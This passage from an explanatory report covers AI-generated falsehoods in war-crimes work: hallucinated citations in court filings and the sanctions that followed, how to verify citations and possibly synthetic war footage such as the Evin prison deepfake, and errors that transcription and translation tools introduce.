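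Models can also invent parts of the court record. In a murder appeal in New Mexico, ChatGPT made up police testimony, and the state's high court fined the lawyer who filed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Appeals from long war-crimes trials depend on transcripts that run to tens of thousands of pages, so a false reference to a witness's testimony could be tedious to disprove.

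### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the list of such cases that courts and journalists cite most often. He started it in April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a case when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on content hallucinated by AI. An accusation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin says he makes an exception for some judicial decisions where someone alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. The list therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed, and those that an opponent spotted and the author quietly withdrew. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers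 write with AI.

Case counts are hard to compare across countries. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, counted 1,492 cases from the United States among the 2,184 listed in October, or about two-thirds. But Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. According to Hicks, most cases worldwide involve people without a lawyer, so the total is a poor guide to how professionals behave.

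Counts for a single country also depend on the definition. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a barrister in a £16 million oil dispute relied on an entirely AI-invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. A tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee, which covers several years and includes suspected cases, had reached 100 by late October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

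New cases seem to be getting rarer. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and only 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Lawyers also appear to be using AI more, which would make the fall more impressive. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students on summer jobs at firms had used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

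Some of the fall may disappear because cases reach the list late. The list grew by 150 between mid-October and 23 November, more than the total for the whole fourth quarter, so roughly 30 or more of the additions were probably older decisions. Better tools may also leave errors that are harder to spot than a nonexistent case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal tools, even though these retrieve real documents before they answer. Current versions may do better. A California lawyer who got into trouble in 2025 had used such a tool, whose maker, the lawyer said, advertised "hallucination-free legal citations".

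### International courts

In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights, which has dealt with several armed conflicts, barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing or assisting anyone before it because of her AI citations. The Court's *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026) describes three kinds of error in her written observations: some cases did not exist, some judgments were real but the paragraphs she cited were fictitious, and other judgments were real but either irrelevant or plainly against her.

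The lawyer admitted that she had used AI and had not checked the case law sufficiently. The judges called this an understatement, because she had not checked some of the references at all. A cursory look at HUDOC, the court's free database, would have exposed many of them.

No such incident at the ICC appears to have made the news by early December 2026. There may have been none, or someone may have caught a false citation and corrected it out of public view, since many of the court's filings are confidential. The court has some protection because its judges have legal staff who look up citations, as the associates did in Victoria. But several features of international criminal law make checking harder than in a domestic court.

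War-crimes case law is scattered. An English lawyer can find most of the recent English judgments in one National Archives database, but a brief on attacks against hospitals might cite the ICC, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the Special Court for Sierra Leone and a national court in Germany, which all publish their decisions in different places and number them differently.

The sources are also in different languages. The ICC works in English and French, while a German court's judgment on torture in Syria is in German. An English quotation from that judgment is a translation, perhaps by a chatbot, so searching the original for the quoted words will find nothing even if the quotation is faithful.

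The confidentiality that protects witnesses also makes false references harder for outsiders to detect. At the ICC, the reference number of a confidential filing ends in "Conf". An outsider who cannot find such a filing cannot tell whether it is confidential or fabricated. The parties and the judges can usually find out by looking for it.

A defence team may consist of a few people facing a case file that the prosecution spent years building. Tired people with too much to read are the most tempted to use a chatbot that can produce a paragraph with footnotes. The High Court considered this sort of excuse in *Ayinde* and held that a lack of textbooks or subscriptions was marginal mitigation at most, because the barrister could have used a free website or a library.

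The ICC's 2005 code of conduct for counsel, which applies to defence lawyers and those who represent victims, long predates AI chatbots. Article 24 forbids counsel to deceive the court or knowingly mislead it, and requires them to correct their own or their assistants' erroneous statements as soon as possible after learning of the error. Article 7 requires them to keep up their knowledge of the court's law and to supervise their staff, including researchers.

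A lawyer who files an invented case in good faith has not knowingly misled anyone, so the rules on competence and supervision seem to fit better. The duty to correct applies once the other side writes that it cannot find the case. An answer like the law centre's in *Ayinde* would then be worse than the original mistake. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban. Prosecutors have a separate code. The ICC Bar Association, which represents counsel at the court, also offered training on AI in 2026.

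### Reports that no opponent tests

No opposing party has a deadline to reply to an NGO's report on the hospital strike, and no judge's assistant asks for copies of its sources. The NGO may have a legal reviewer, but a reviewer who agrees with the conclusion is in the same position as the prosecutors in Victoria.

An invented judgment in the report could then spread in the same way as the misidentified hospital clip, from the NGO to a UN inquiry and then to a lawyer who cites the UN. This is a foreseeable risk rather than a documented incident.

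A judge would probably soon spot an invented authority, since judges are supposed to know the law and have staff who can look it up. Other readers are more exposed, such as an official deciding whether to stop arms exports, who may have only the report and an afternoon to consider it.

But the government that the report accuses has good reason to check the footnotes. If it finds a judgment that doesn't exist, it can publicly ask what else the NGO made up, and that question will do more damage than the false footnote did. The nurse's statement is no less true, but fewer people will read it. NGOs therefore have a strong interest in checking their citations as carefully as an opponent might.

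### A three-step check

Checking an authority means asking whether it exists, whether it says what the author claims, and whether it still stands. The order matters because each question is more work than the one before. Suppose that the memo on the hospital strike contains this:

> An attacker must warn a hospital before it loses its protection (*Prosecutor v. Marenko*, ICC-01/04-01/06-2842, paragraph 412).

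There is no *Marenko* case. The name is made up for this example, but the number is real.

**Does it exist?** The number is the best place to start. In ICC numbering, 01/04 is the first situation opened in 2004, the Democratic Republic of the Congo; 01/06 is the first case of 2006; and 2842 is the document. The researcher enters the number on the court's website or in the ICC Legal Tools Database, a free online library of international criminal law that also holds documents from other tribunals and national courts. The search leads to the 2012 judgment against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the court convicted of crimes involving child soldiers. So the number belongs to another case, as happened with *El Gendi*.

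Searching for the name is useful too, but the researcher has to read the results. In *Ayinde*, the barrister's lawyers found the five fake cases online only in the first judge's ruling that they were fake and in news coverage of that ruling.

If a document is not in the databases, it may still exist, because it may be confidential or the databases may be incomplete. The council's solicitor and the associates in Victoria both asked for a copy. This is an easy test, because a lawyer who has read a judgment can normally send it.

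To check whether a source says what it is cited for, someone has to open it, find the paragraph, and read the surrounding text. In an Israeli case in Charlotin's database, a party quoted one of the judge's own earlier judgments to her. She found that the judgment did not contain the quotation or even deal with the legal question.

A genuine sentence can also mislead. International judgments often contain many pages summarising the prosecution and defence arguments before the judges' own reasoning, and a dissenting opinion may follow at the end. A word search will return sentences from all of these parts, so the researcher should check that a quoted sentence is the court's own view and compare any translated quotation with the original.

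American lawyers can use commercial services, such as Shepard's and KeyCite, to check whether a judgment still stands. These services flag a judgment when a later court overturns or criticises it. Nothing as complete seems to exist for international criminal law, so the researcher has to look for an appeal by hand.

This step catches real authorities that have since been overturned, which a language model may well cite confidently because so much text discusses them. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly by treating shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeals judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard and acquitted him by a majority. An analyst who took the standard from the 2011 judgment would be citing a real passage for a rule the tribunal had rejected.

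Claims about which states are parties to a treaty need the same check. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, so a 2024 memo that correctly listed it as a party now needs updating.

At five minutes per authority, checking a brief with 120 authorities takes ten hours, which is a lot for a small team. Software can help establish whether an authority exists. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, builds free tools that compare citations with real court records, and Charlotin has built a reference checker. A team short of time should still confirm that every authority exists, and can then spend most of its reading time on those on which the argument depends. It also helps to note beside each citation who opened the document and when, so that the next person does not have to assume that somebody did.

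In the hospital memo, *Marenko* fails the first question, but the rule about warnings is correct. The rule is in Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which every state has joined, so the researcher can cite that instead.

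## Verifying online images and video when the scene may be synthetic

No database lists every genuine video, so investigators who doubt a clip of a hospital strike can't look it up as they would a judgment in a court's database. They have to examine the account that posted it, the data in the file, and the street it shows, and compare the clip with whatever else people saw or recorded that day.

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is the main international guidance on verifying online images and video. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. The protocol covers an online investigation from the first search to the final report and does not depend on particular software.

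After investigators find and save an item, they verify it in three parts. In source analysis, they ask who made and posted the item. In technical analysis, they examine the file itself. In content analysis, they compare what the item shows with what they know about the place, time and event. They should then consider the results together, because a false video can easily pass one check and fail another.

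### Finding the first copy

Suppose an investigator finds the hospital clip on X. She saves an untouched copy and works on a duplicate. Then she takes stills from several moments in the clip and runs a reverse image search to find web pages with the same or similar pictures.

A reporter for New Lines Magazine searched Google, Bing and Yandex for copies of a video of a school in Minab, Iran, after a strike on 28 February 2026, and found none from before that day.

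Reverse image search is good at catching old footage with a new caption. It does little against a newly generated video because, like genuine new footage, the video has no earlier copy to find.

Even with real footage, investigators can rarely be sure that they have the original post. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" because a platform may have deleted an earlier copy, or the clip may have circulated in a private messaging group first. For example, a person who filmed a hospital from across the street may have sent the clip to a relative, and the account that posted it publicly may have found it after it had passed through three groups.

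The investigator also reads the account's other posts to see whether they suggest that its owner is in the city. This test is weaker now that posting histories are easy to fake.

The person who filmed a video is much harder to fake than the video. If investigators can reach that person safely, he or she can give them the original file and any other clips from that day, and show them the spot where it was filmed.

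A clip may still be usable if investigators never find the person who posted it. *Open-source imagery is transforming investigations of international crimes* (Zarmsky, Koenig and McDermott, 2024) describes a video of the killing of two women and two children in Cameroon in 2018. Nobody knew who had posted it, but BBC journalists verified it from what it showed, and it helped to convict the killers.

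### Reading the file

A video file may contain metadata, such as the time, place and device of recording. Social media platforms usually remove it. They also convert uploads into new files, so any remaining metadata may describe the platform's copy rather than the original. This is one reason to look for the person who recorded the video, who may still have the original file.

Metadata can also mislead without anyone meaning it to. In Counsel, a magazine for barristers, a group of digital evidence experts describe a video with two creation dates. Researchers worked out that one was the date of filming and the other was the date someone saved the file to a computer.

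A forger can edit metadata to give a generated clip of a hospital the right date and coordinates. Metadata that matches the caption is therefore only weak evidence for it, but a mismatch needs an explanation.

Technical analysis also includes looking for traces of editing or generation. Full Fact asked two forensics experts about supposed security camera footage from an Iranian base during a missile strike. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo noticed a doorframe that warped, a map board that seemed to expand and contract, and computer monitors that did not move during the explosion.

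Mistakes like these are a good reason to reject a clip, but their absence is only weak evidence that a clip is real, because generators are improving and heavy compression hides such mistakes. Detection software also tends to do worse on grainy footage, and most war footage is grainy.

Genuine and generated clips can appear in the same video, so investigators need to check each clip separately. Schenk (2025), in *Fact Check*, examined a viral compilation of supposed security footage from Iranian missile bases. Several clips had glitches typical of AI, but one came from an Iranian television station.

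### Matching the place and the time

Geolocation means working out where someone recorded an image. In the hospital clip, the investigator sees a water tank, a row of trees, and a wall with a gap in it. She looks for the same arrangement in satellite images. Each feature is common, but few places have all three in the same positions.

A synthetic video can pass a location check if its maker started from a real photograph of the place. An image-to-video tool animates a still picture and keeps the buildings where they were, so a match proves only that somebody once took a photograph there.

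Some places are easier to fake than others. According to OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), AI videos from this year's war in Iran typically lacked the details of a specific location unless it was a well-known landmark. This is probably because pictures of landmarks are easy to find. Investigators should therefore give more weight to a match with a back street than to a match with a famous gate. They should also compare the clip with the most recent pictures they can get, since a forger may have used a photograph taken before a sign went up or a tree was cut down.

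Chronolocation means working out when someone recorded an image, often from shadows. The calculation is simple if the ground is flat:

tan(height of the sun in degrees) = height of the object ÷ length of its shadow

If a 3-metre post casts a 2.1-metre shadow, the sun is 55 degrees above the horizon. The sun passes that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, so the investigator also needs the direction of the shadow to tell which it was. She still cannot get the date from the shadow, because the sun follows nearly the same path on two dates each year, one on either side of midsummer.

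Shadows are better at ruling out a date than confirming one. At midday in Tehran, a 3-metre post casts a shadow of about 65 centimetres in late June and about 4.6 metres in mid-January. If someone animates a January photograph to fake a June explosion, the video will probably keep the January shadows. A careful forger would avoid this mismatch by choosing a photograph taken in the right season and at about the right hour.

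### Evidence from outside the clip

A forger controls everything inside the frame, so the best checks use evidence from outside it.

Another person's footage of the same explosion is especially useful because the investigator can compare the shape of the smoke, the direction of the wind and the parked cars. She can also check the sound, since a camera 700 metres away should record the bang about two seconds after the flash. A forger who generates several views has to make all of these details agree. A recording that the investigator copies herself from a shop's security system is harder to fake than a second clip posted on X.

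Investigators should get satellite images from the company that holds the originals, because a forger on social media cannot alter the company's archive. Anyone can generate a picture that looks like a satellite image, such as the one on the cover of the Berkeley Protocol. People can also misread genuine images. After a paramilitary group captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher in October 2025, social media users shared a satellite image that supposedly showed fresh blood on the ground, and Misbar's *Satellite Image Does Not Show Recent Blood in Sudan's El Fasher* (2025) debunked the claim.

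Craters and weapon fragments can show that a munition landed, and sometimes what kind it was, if someone photographs them before the site is cleaned. The nurse can describe what she heard and saw. It is probably best to take her account before showing her the clip, so that the clip doesn't influence her memory.

All this may prove beyond doubt that a missile hit the hospital without necessarily proving that the clip is a recording of the strike.

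### The Evin prison video

On 23 June 2025, during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli forces bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran held many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said at least 80 people died.

Two human rights groups documented the attack. Human Rights Watch interviewed 22 people for *Iran* (2025) and used satellite images, heat data, videos and witness accounts to place the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. It found eight apparent impact sites. Shadows in two videos from a street north of the prison showed that they were filmed around noon. Amnesty International verified 22 videos and 59 photographs and interviewed 23 people for its report, *Iran*.

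The evidence had gaps. Iran does not let independent human rights groups in, so Human Rights Watch could not visit. It found no identifiable weapon fragments in the available pictures. It also could not be certain that all eight sites were direct hits, because its first satellite images had low resolution and workers had begun clearing debris by 25 June. But nobody seriously disputes that the attack happened, and Israel confirmed it the same day.

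The most famous recording of the attack, however, is almost certainly fake. It is a six-second black-and-white clip, apparently from a security camera, in which the prison gate explodes. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, shared it, as did the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD, which later deleted it and added disclaimers, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025).

Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, found the clip on a network of more than 50 fake X accounts, which they called PRISONBREAK. The network was urging Iranians to overthrow their government. The researchers' timeline shows how quickly it worked:

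| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account posts about an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05 | Another PRISONBREAK account posts the gate video |
| 12:06 | Someone posts the first apparently genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers found on X |
| 12:09 | An account outside the network posts an AI video of the prison burning |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
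| 12:36 | The network starts telling people to go to the prison and free the prisoners |

So for about a minute, the fake may have been the only video of the attack on X.

### How the Evin video did on each check

A reverse image search was harder than usual because the clip was grainy and its maker had removed the colour. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley, told ABC News that the picture quality was also too poor for his team's models to analyse.

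Geolocation would have supported the clip, because the gate in it looks like the gate of Evin prison. Corroboration would have seemed to support it too, because Israel had bombed the prison and the strikes had destroyed the main entrance.

Bare shrubs showed that the clip was fake. DW found a 2023 photograph of the gate that matched the clip down to the shrubs and missing tiles. The photograph was taken in winter, but the attack was in June, and genuine pictures of the damage show trees and bushes in leaf. Farid thought someone had probably fed the old photograph into an image-to-video tool. The clip also had smaller mistakes. CBS News reported that the sign above the door was wrong, and ABC News noticed that the straight lines of a door wobbled after the blast.

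Investigators don't quite agree on where the picture came from. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, trace it to a 2021 article, two years earlier than DW's. Either date makes the photograph far too old.

It is a little worrying that so much depended on some shrubs, because investigators would have had much less to go on if the forger had found a summer photograph. They could still have asked who owned the security camera and where it was mounted. They could also have asked who copied the footage and posted it while bombs were falling on the building, which nobody seems to have explained.

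Even though the attack was real, the fake video matters because it gives a false account of how the attack happened. Alimardani and Gregory point out that it depicts a clean precision strike, whereas the real bombs killed prisoners' relatives and people in the neighbourhood. An investigator who used the clip to judge how much care the attackers took would be relying on details made up by an AI system.

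### Who made it

Fittarelli and colleagues could not conclusively say who ran PRISONBREAK. They thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one. They considered US involvement less likely and involvement by another government unlikely. They argued that the 12:05 post points to a premeditated operation because it appeared while the strikes were still going on.

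The argument is plausible but not conclusive. The post appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and a six-second clip doesn't take long to generate. The researchers accept that a professional group could conceivably have made the content quickly without advance notice. Amnesty International says the video first appeared on Persian-language Telegram channels and that it could not trace the original source. If so, the X account may have copied the clip.

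The evidence that the accounts were fake is stronger. All of them date from 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after January 2025, mostly during office hours. About half were apparently registered with the same unusual email domain. An investigator who looked at only one account would have missed most of this.

The network also reused real footage. One account took a video of people in a neighbourhood chanting against Iran's supreme leader, cropped it, changed the colours, and posted it six days later as if it had been filmed in the account holder's own neighbourhood. In another case, someone appears to have taken the sound from a video by the broadcaster VOA and laid it over different pictures.

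The network also made a fake BBC Persian bulletin that included the Evin clip. Anyone who checked whether other outlets had run the clip might have found this bulletin and counted it as corroboration. They might also have found the real BBC, which had mistaken the clip for genuine footage.

### A clip that experts could not agree on

Eight days before the Evin attack, Iranian state media circulated a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. It showed a bombed apartment building, damaged cars and burst water pipes. Alimardani and Gregory write that other evidence confirmed the strike and the number of civilian casualties, but that experts disagreed about the video.

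Some advanced detection tools found signs of generative AI, and some specialists pointed to physical inconsistencies, but the BBC's verification team and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. The clip was a recording of a security-camera screen and lacked the original metadata, and the authors call the case unresolved.

An investigator can prove the strike with the other evidence without settling whether the clip is synthetic. She can leave the clip out or describe it as unverified. She would need a firmer answer if the clip were her only evidence for an important detail, such as how many missiles landed.

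### Older staged and misattributed footage

Most false war footage still doesn't require AI. Experts on digital evidence say in Counsel that the most common kind they have seen is old content with a new caption. By 2024, people had passed off footage from Syria, Yemen, Egypt and Sweden as scenes from the war in Gaza.

Zarmsky and colleagues recount that in 2019, news outlets broadcast a video from a Kentucky gun range, thinking it showed a Turkish attack on northern Syria. This kind of mistake is relatively easy to correct because the footage has already appeared elsewhere.

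The 2014 "Syrian hero boy" video was harder to verify than recycled footage. It appeared to show a boy rescuing a girl from gunfire in Syria, but a professional crew had filmed it on a set in Malta. People watched and shared it millions of times before the truth came out. The footage was new, so there was no older copy to find, and a forensic examiner would have found a real recording of real children.

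The account that posted the video was a better clue. It had never posted a video like this before, which was odd, because people who filmed the Syrian war tended to post often. The location could have helped as well, since the video was shot on a film set in Malta that doesn't match any street in Syria.

Like a staged film, a synthetic video is new footage, but it can show the street where the event supposedly happened and doesn't need a film crew. Early deepfakes were often too crude for this to matter much. In 2022, a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender was soon debunked, and platforms removed it.

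### Does the protocol still work?

In December 2025, Rewald and colleagues argued that the Berkeley Protocol's three checks assume a human source whose credibility investigators can assess and a recording with a verifiable link to a physical event. With generative AI, the source may be an algorithm. The scene may be fictional even if every detail is consistent, which weakens geolocation and chronolocation.

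The Evin video supports much of this criticism. It showed the right gate, and real explosions were happening behind it. But a recording with a human source and a physical event could always be false, as the Syrian hero boy film was. The protocol also separates internal consistency, meaning that a clip doesn't contradict itself, from external corroboration. AI has made internal consistency much easier to fake than external corroboration.

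Rewald and colleagues would keep the protocol. They think its core is still highly relevant: corroboration, a sceptical attitude, and an unbroken chain of custody from the moment of collection. One of their suggestions is to review where a video came from before anyone watches it, because a vivid scene can keep influencing people who know it is fake.

They also worry that investigators will overreact and demand so much corroboration that they leave good evidence unused. This seems a serious risk for small organisations. In *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*, Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat (2025) says that reverse image search, geolocation and chronolocation still work, but that investigators now waste more time on AI material. He says that they should not treat a clip as evidence if they cannot verify it.

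As of early December 2026, the 2022 edition of OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* appears to be the latest and to have no AI supplement.

### Minab and El Fasher

Investigators have successfully used older verification methods on recent videos. A strike at Minab killed more than 165 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, according to the Associated Press (2026). President Trump blamed Iran, but eight days later a video appeared that seemed to show a US cruise missile hitting the compound.

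PolitiFact reports that Bellingcat compared the trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite images, used shadows to check the time of day, and found no sign of AI. OPB adds that the sign at the entrance to a clinic also matched. A forger could have copied a few of these details from pictures published after the attack, but would have had to get all of them right for a little-known place.

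The investigators also had evidence that did not depend on the video. Experts who studied satellite images told the Associated Press that a quick succession of bombs had probably hit the compound. The strike damaged seven buildings, and a short clip of one missile cannot show what hit each of them.

The Iran war also produced many fakes. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (March 2026), anlen and Alimardani described synthetic bombing scenes circulating alongside genuine recordings.

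In El Fasher, many of the genuine videos came from the suspected perpetrators. Fighters of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) filmed killings and detentions and posted the footage online. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Killing Fields of El Fasher*, journalists saved dozens of these videos and checked landmarks, vegetation, road layout and shadows to work out where and when the fighters had filmed them.

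False videos of the same forces spread at the same time. DW examined one that supposedly showed RSF fighters terrorising a mother and her children and rated it false, but noted that the RSF had committed atrocities. People who already believe an accusation may be less careful with a video that supports it, especially when the accusation is true.

Satellite images again provided separate evidence. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) reports that a Yale laboratory found at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains in and around the city. The images strongly support the claim that mass killings took place, but they can't show that a particular video is genuine unless its location and date also match the images.

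### Help for people who judge other people's checks

Judges and members of UN inquiries rarely geolocate videos themselves, so they have to decide whether someone else's analysis is sound. *Evaluating digital open source imagery* (McDermott Rees, Murray and colleagues, 2024) is a guide written for them, and came partly out of the TRUE research project. It explains the common techniques and their shortcomings, and covers authenticity, metadata, source, location and time.

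In an introduction to the guide, Vazquez Llorente, Zarmsky and Murray (2024) say that open-source material should add to traditional evidence, not replace it. They also note that inauthentic images may have evidential value. The Evin video, for example, is good evidence that someone tried to deceive Iranians about the bombing, even though it is bad evidence about the bombing itself.

Some of those who wrote the guide train judges, lawyers and police. In Counsel, they say the question they hear most often is whether software can simply tell if an item is real. They advise against relying on such software, and think a witness who can explain the checks, or who filmed the video, may be more useful.

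A judge can follow those checks more easily if the investigator writes down what supports the strike separately from what supports the clip. For the hospital, her note might look like this:

The first copy of the clip we found was posted on X at 4:02 p.m. by an anonymous account, and we have not identified the person who filmed it. The file has no original metadata. We saw no signs of generation, but the clip is heavily compressed. The wall, trees and water tank match a satellite image from the previous week, and the shadows fit early afternoon. The nurse's account, a crater, and satellite images from before and after support the claim that a strike took place. Support for the clip itself comes from a shop's security camera, which recorded the same smoke from another angle. We copied that file from the shop's own system. We do not know who fired the missile or what type it was.

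Without the shop's recording, the note would still contain good evidence that a missile hit the hospital, but the clip would be much weaker evidence.

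## False content introduced by investigators' own AI tools

The nurse's account of the hospital strike may pass through several AI tools before anyone quotes it. One tool transcribes her recorded speech, another translates the transcript into English, and a third summarizes the translation. Each can add something she never said or omit something she did say. If a colleague then quotes the summary as her words, the case file contains a fabricated source, even though everyone involved was honest.

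No publicly known war-crimes case seems to have depended on false content from investigators' own AI tools, so for now this is a foreseeable risk. But researchers have documented such errors in other settings, particularly in transcription.

### How a transcript gains words

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, turns recordings into text. It works partly like a language model, because it predicts each word from both the sound and the words it has already produced. Clear speech mostly determines the next word, but a pause or the noise of a generator provides little information about what that word should be. Whisper may then add text that is plausible given the preceding words.

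In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips of recorded English interviews through Whisper in April and May 2023. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for passages that changed between runs and had more words than the human transcript, then checked them by hand. They found invented text in 1.4% of the transcripts.

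The audio segments in the study averaged ten seconds, so an hour-long interview would contain about 360 of them. At the rate the study found, Whisper would invent text in about five. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% included harmful content, such as violence or made-up names. In one case, the speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a passage that included "so he killed a number of people".

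Recordings with longer silences led to more invented content, and people with aphasia pause more. Grieving witnesses may also pause a lot, although the study did not test this.

Whisper had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 recordings that had triggered inventions still did so. Services from five other companies produced none on those recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The test was a little unfair to Whisper, because the researchers had picked the recordings because Whisper had failed on them, and another company's service might have failed on different ones.

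### Newer speech recognisers

Later tests found invented text in the output of other companies' speech-recognition systems. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people marked invented words in transcripts from seven systems, including three from Nvidia. Depending on the system, 21% to 44% of the clips had invented text in their transcripts. The researchers had chosen clips on which the systems disagreed, so the figures don't measure how often systems invent text in ordinary use, but they do show that an otherwise good transcript can contain invented text. A language model judged that at least a quarter of each system's inventions seriously changed the meaning.

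Tests on recordings without speech give high rates, but they vary with the set-up:

- Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise. The test left out one of Whisper's usual safeguards.
- An earlier test, which *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises, found that the same model produced some text for 40.3% of recordings without speech.
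- In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers (Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR) produced text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files.

Whisper large-v3 is no longer the most accurate speech recogniser, but according to Zolkepli people still download it about 4.6 million times a month, far more than its open rivals. An NGO can run it on a laptop without sending a witness's recording to a company's servers.

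Noise also leads to more invented text when a recording contains speech. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found few inventions in transcripts of parliamentary speeches, but rates of up to 20% for noisier telephone calls. Intercepted calls between soldiers are probably more like those telephone calls.

Training a speech recogniser to output nothing when nobody speaks may also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that produced words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for ordinary Whisper large-v3. A version that Zolkepli trained on both silence and spoken phrases did better on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

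### Arabic dialects and Pashto

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + added words + missing words) ÷ words actually spoken

Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that this measure can hide invented text. Suppose the nurse gives a 200-word answer. A transcript with 20 harmless spelling mistakes has an error rate of 10%. One that is accurate except for an invented six-word sentence has a rate of only 3%, but is much more dangerous.

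The measure is still useful for comparing languages. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems on recent YouTube videos. *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) recorded speakers of 17 Arabic dialects describing pictures, so that no system could have trained on the recordings. *Arab Voices* (2026) compared 14 models. The table gives the best result in each test.

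| Test | Speech | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Syria | 13.8% |
| Tu and colleagues | Iraq | 28.5% |
| Ghahroodi and colleagues | Levantine (includes Syrian and Palestinian) | 33.6% |
| Ghahroodi and colleagues | Sudanese | 30.6% |
| *Arab Voices* | Syrian, two collections | 11.2% and 47.9% |
| *Arab Voices* | Palestinian | 45.6% |
| *Arab Voices* | Sudanese | 36.0% |

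The two Syrian collections show that a single figure is a poor guide to the next recording. Tu and colleagues also left out videos in which noise made most of the speech unintelligible, and a phone recording from a bombed street might well be that noisy. For Pashto, *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) reports error rates of 39.7% and 44.0% for Meta's SeamlessM4T model. None of these tests covers Rohingya or Tigrinya.

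Some of the errors are only differences in spelling, since Arabic dialects have no single standard spelling. *What Is in a WER?* (Hamed, 2026) found that treating common spelling variants as equal cut the error rate on Sudanese Arabic by about 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. It also found that only 85 of the 3,547 rows in a widely used copy of the Sudanese test material matched a recording with the right transcript. Investigators could mismatch witness recordings and transcripts in the same way, and each transcript would look fine until someone played the recording.

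A speech recogniser can also standardise what people say. *Sada-ASR* (2026) describes a system that tends to write Lebanese words in their standard Arabic forms. If a fighter speaks in a video of a killing, his dialect may be a clue to where he comes from, and a transcript in standard Arabic would omit it.

### Translation

When English needs a detail that the original left open, a machine translator has to supply it. The Arabic word *qasf*, for example, can mean shelling by artillery or bombing from the air. If only one side has aircraft, translating a nurse's *qasf* as "air strike" makes her appear to have identified the attacker. A human interpreter could make the same choice, but could also ask her what she meant.

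Tu and colleagues tested four translation systems on everyday speech, including Iraqi but not Syrian Arabic, and concluded that such speech remains difficult to translate. For Iraqi Arabic into Chinese, the best system scored 32.3 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares word sequences with a human translation. The score is not the percentage of the translation that was correct, because two good translations can use different words. It also wouldn't show whether a system had dropped the "not" from "they did not let us leave", a one-word error that reverses the accusation.

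Eckard and Schertzer (2026), in *Humanitarians, beware the lure of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI translations seem good but handle context poorly. They also argue that checking a chatbot's answers takes at least as long as doing the research by hand, which tempts busy staff to skip the check. This is an opinion piece, and the claim about checking time seems too strong for transcripts. Correcting a Syrian transcript with one word in eight wrong is probably quicker than typing it from scratch, though correcting one with nearly half the words wrong, as in the Palestinian test, may not be.

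### Summaries of interviews

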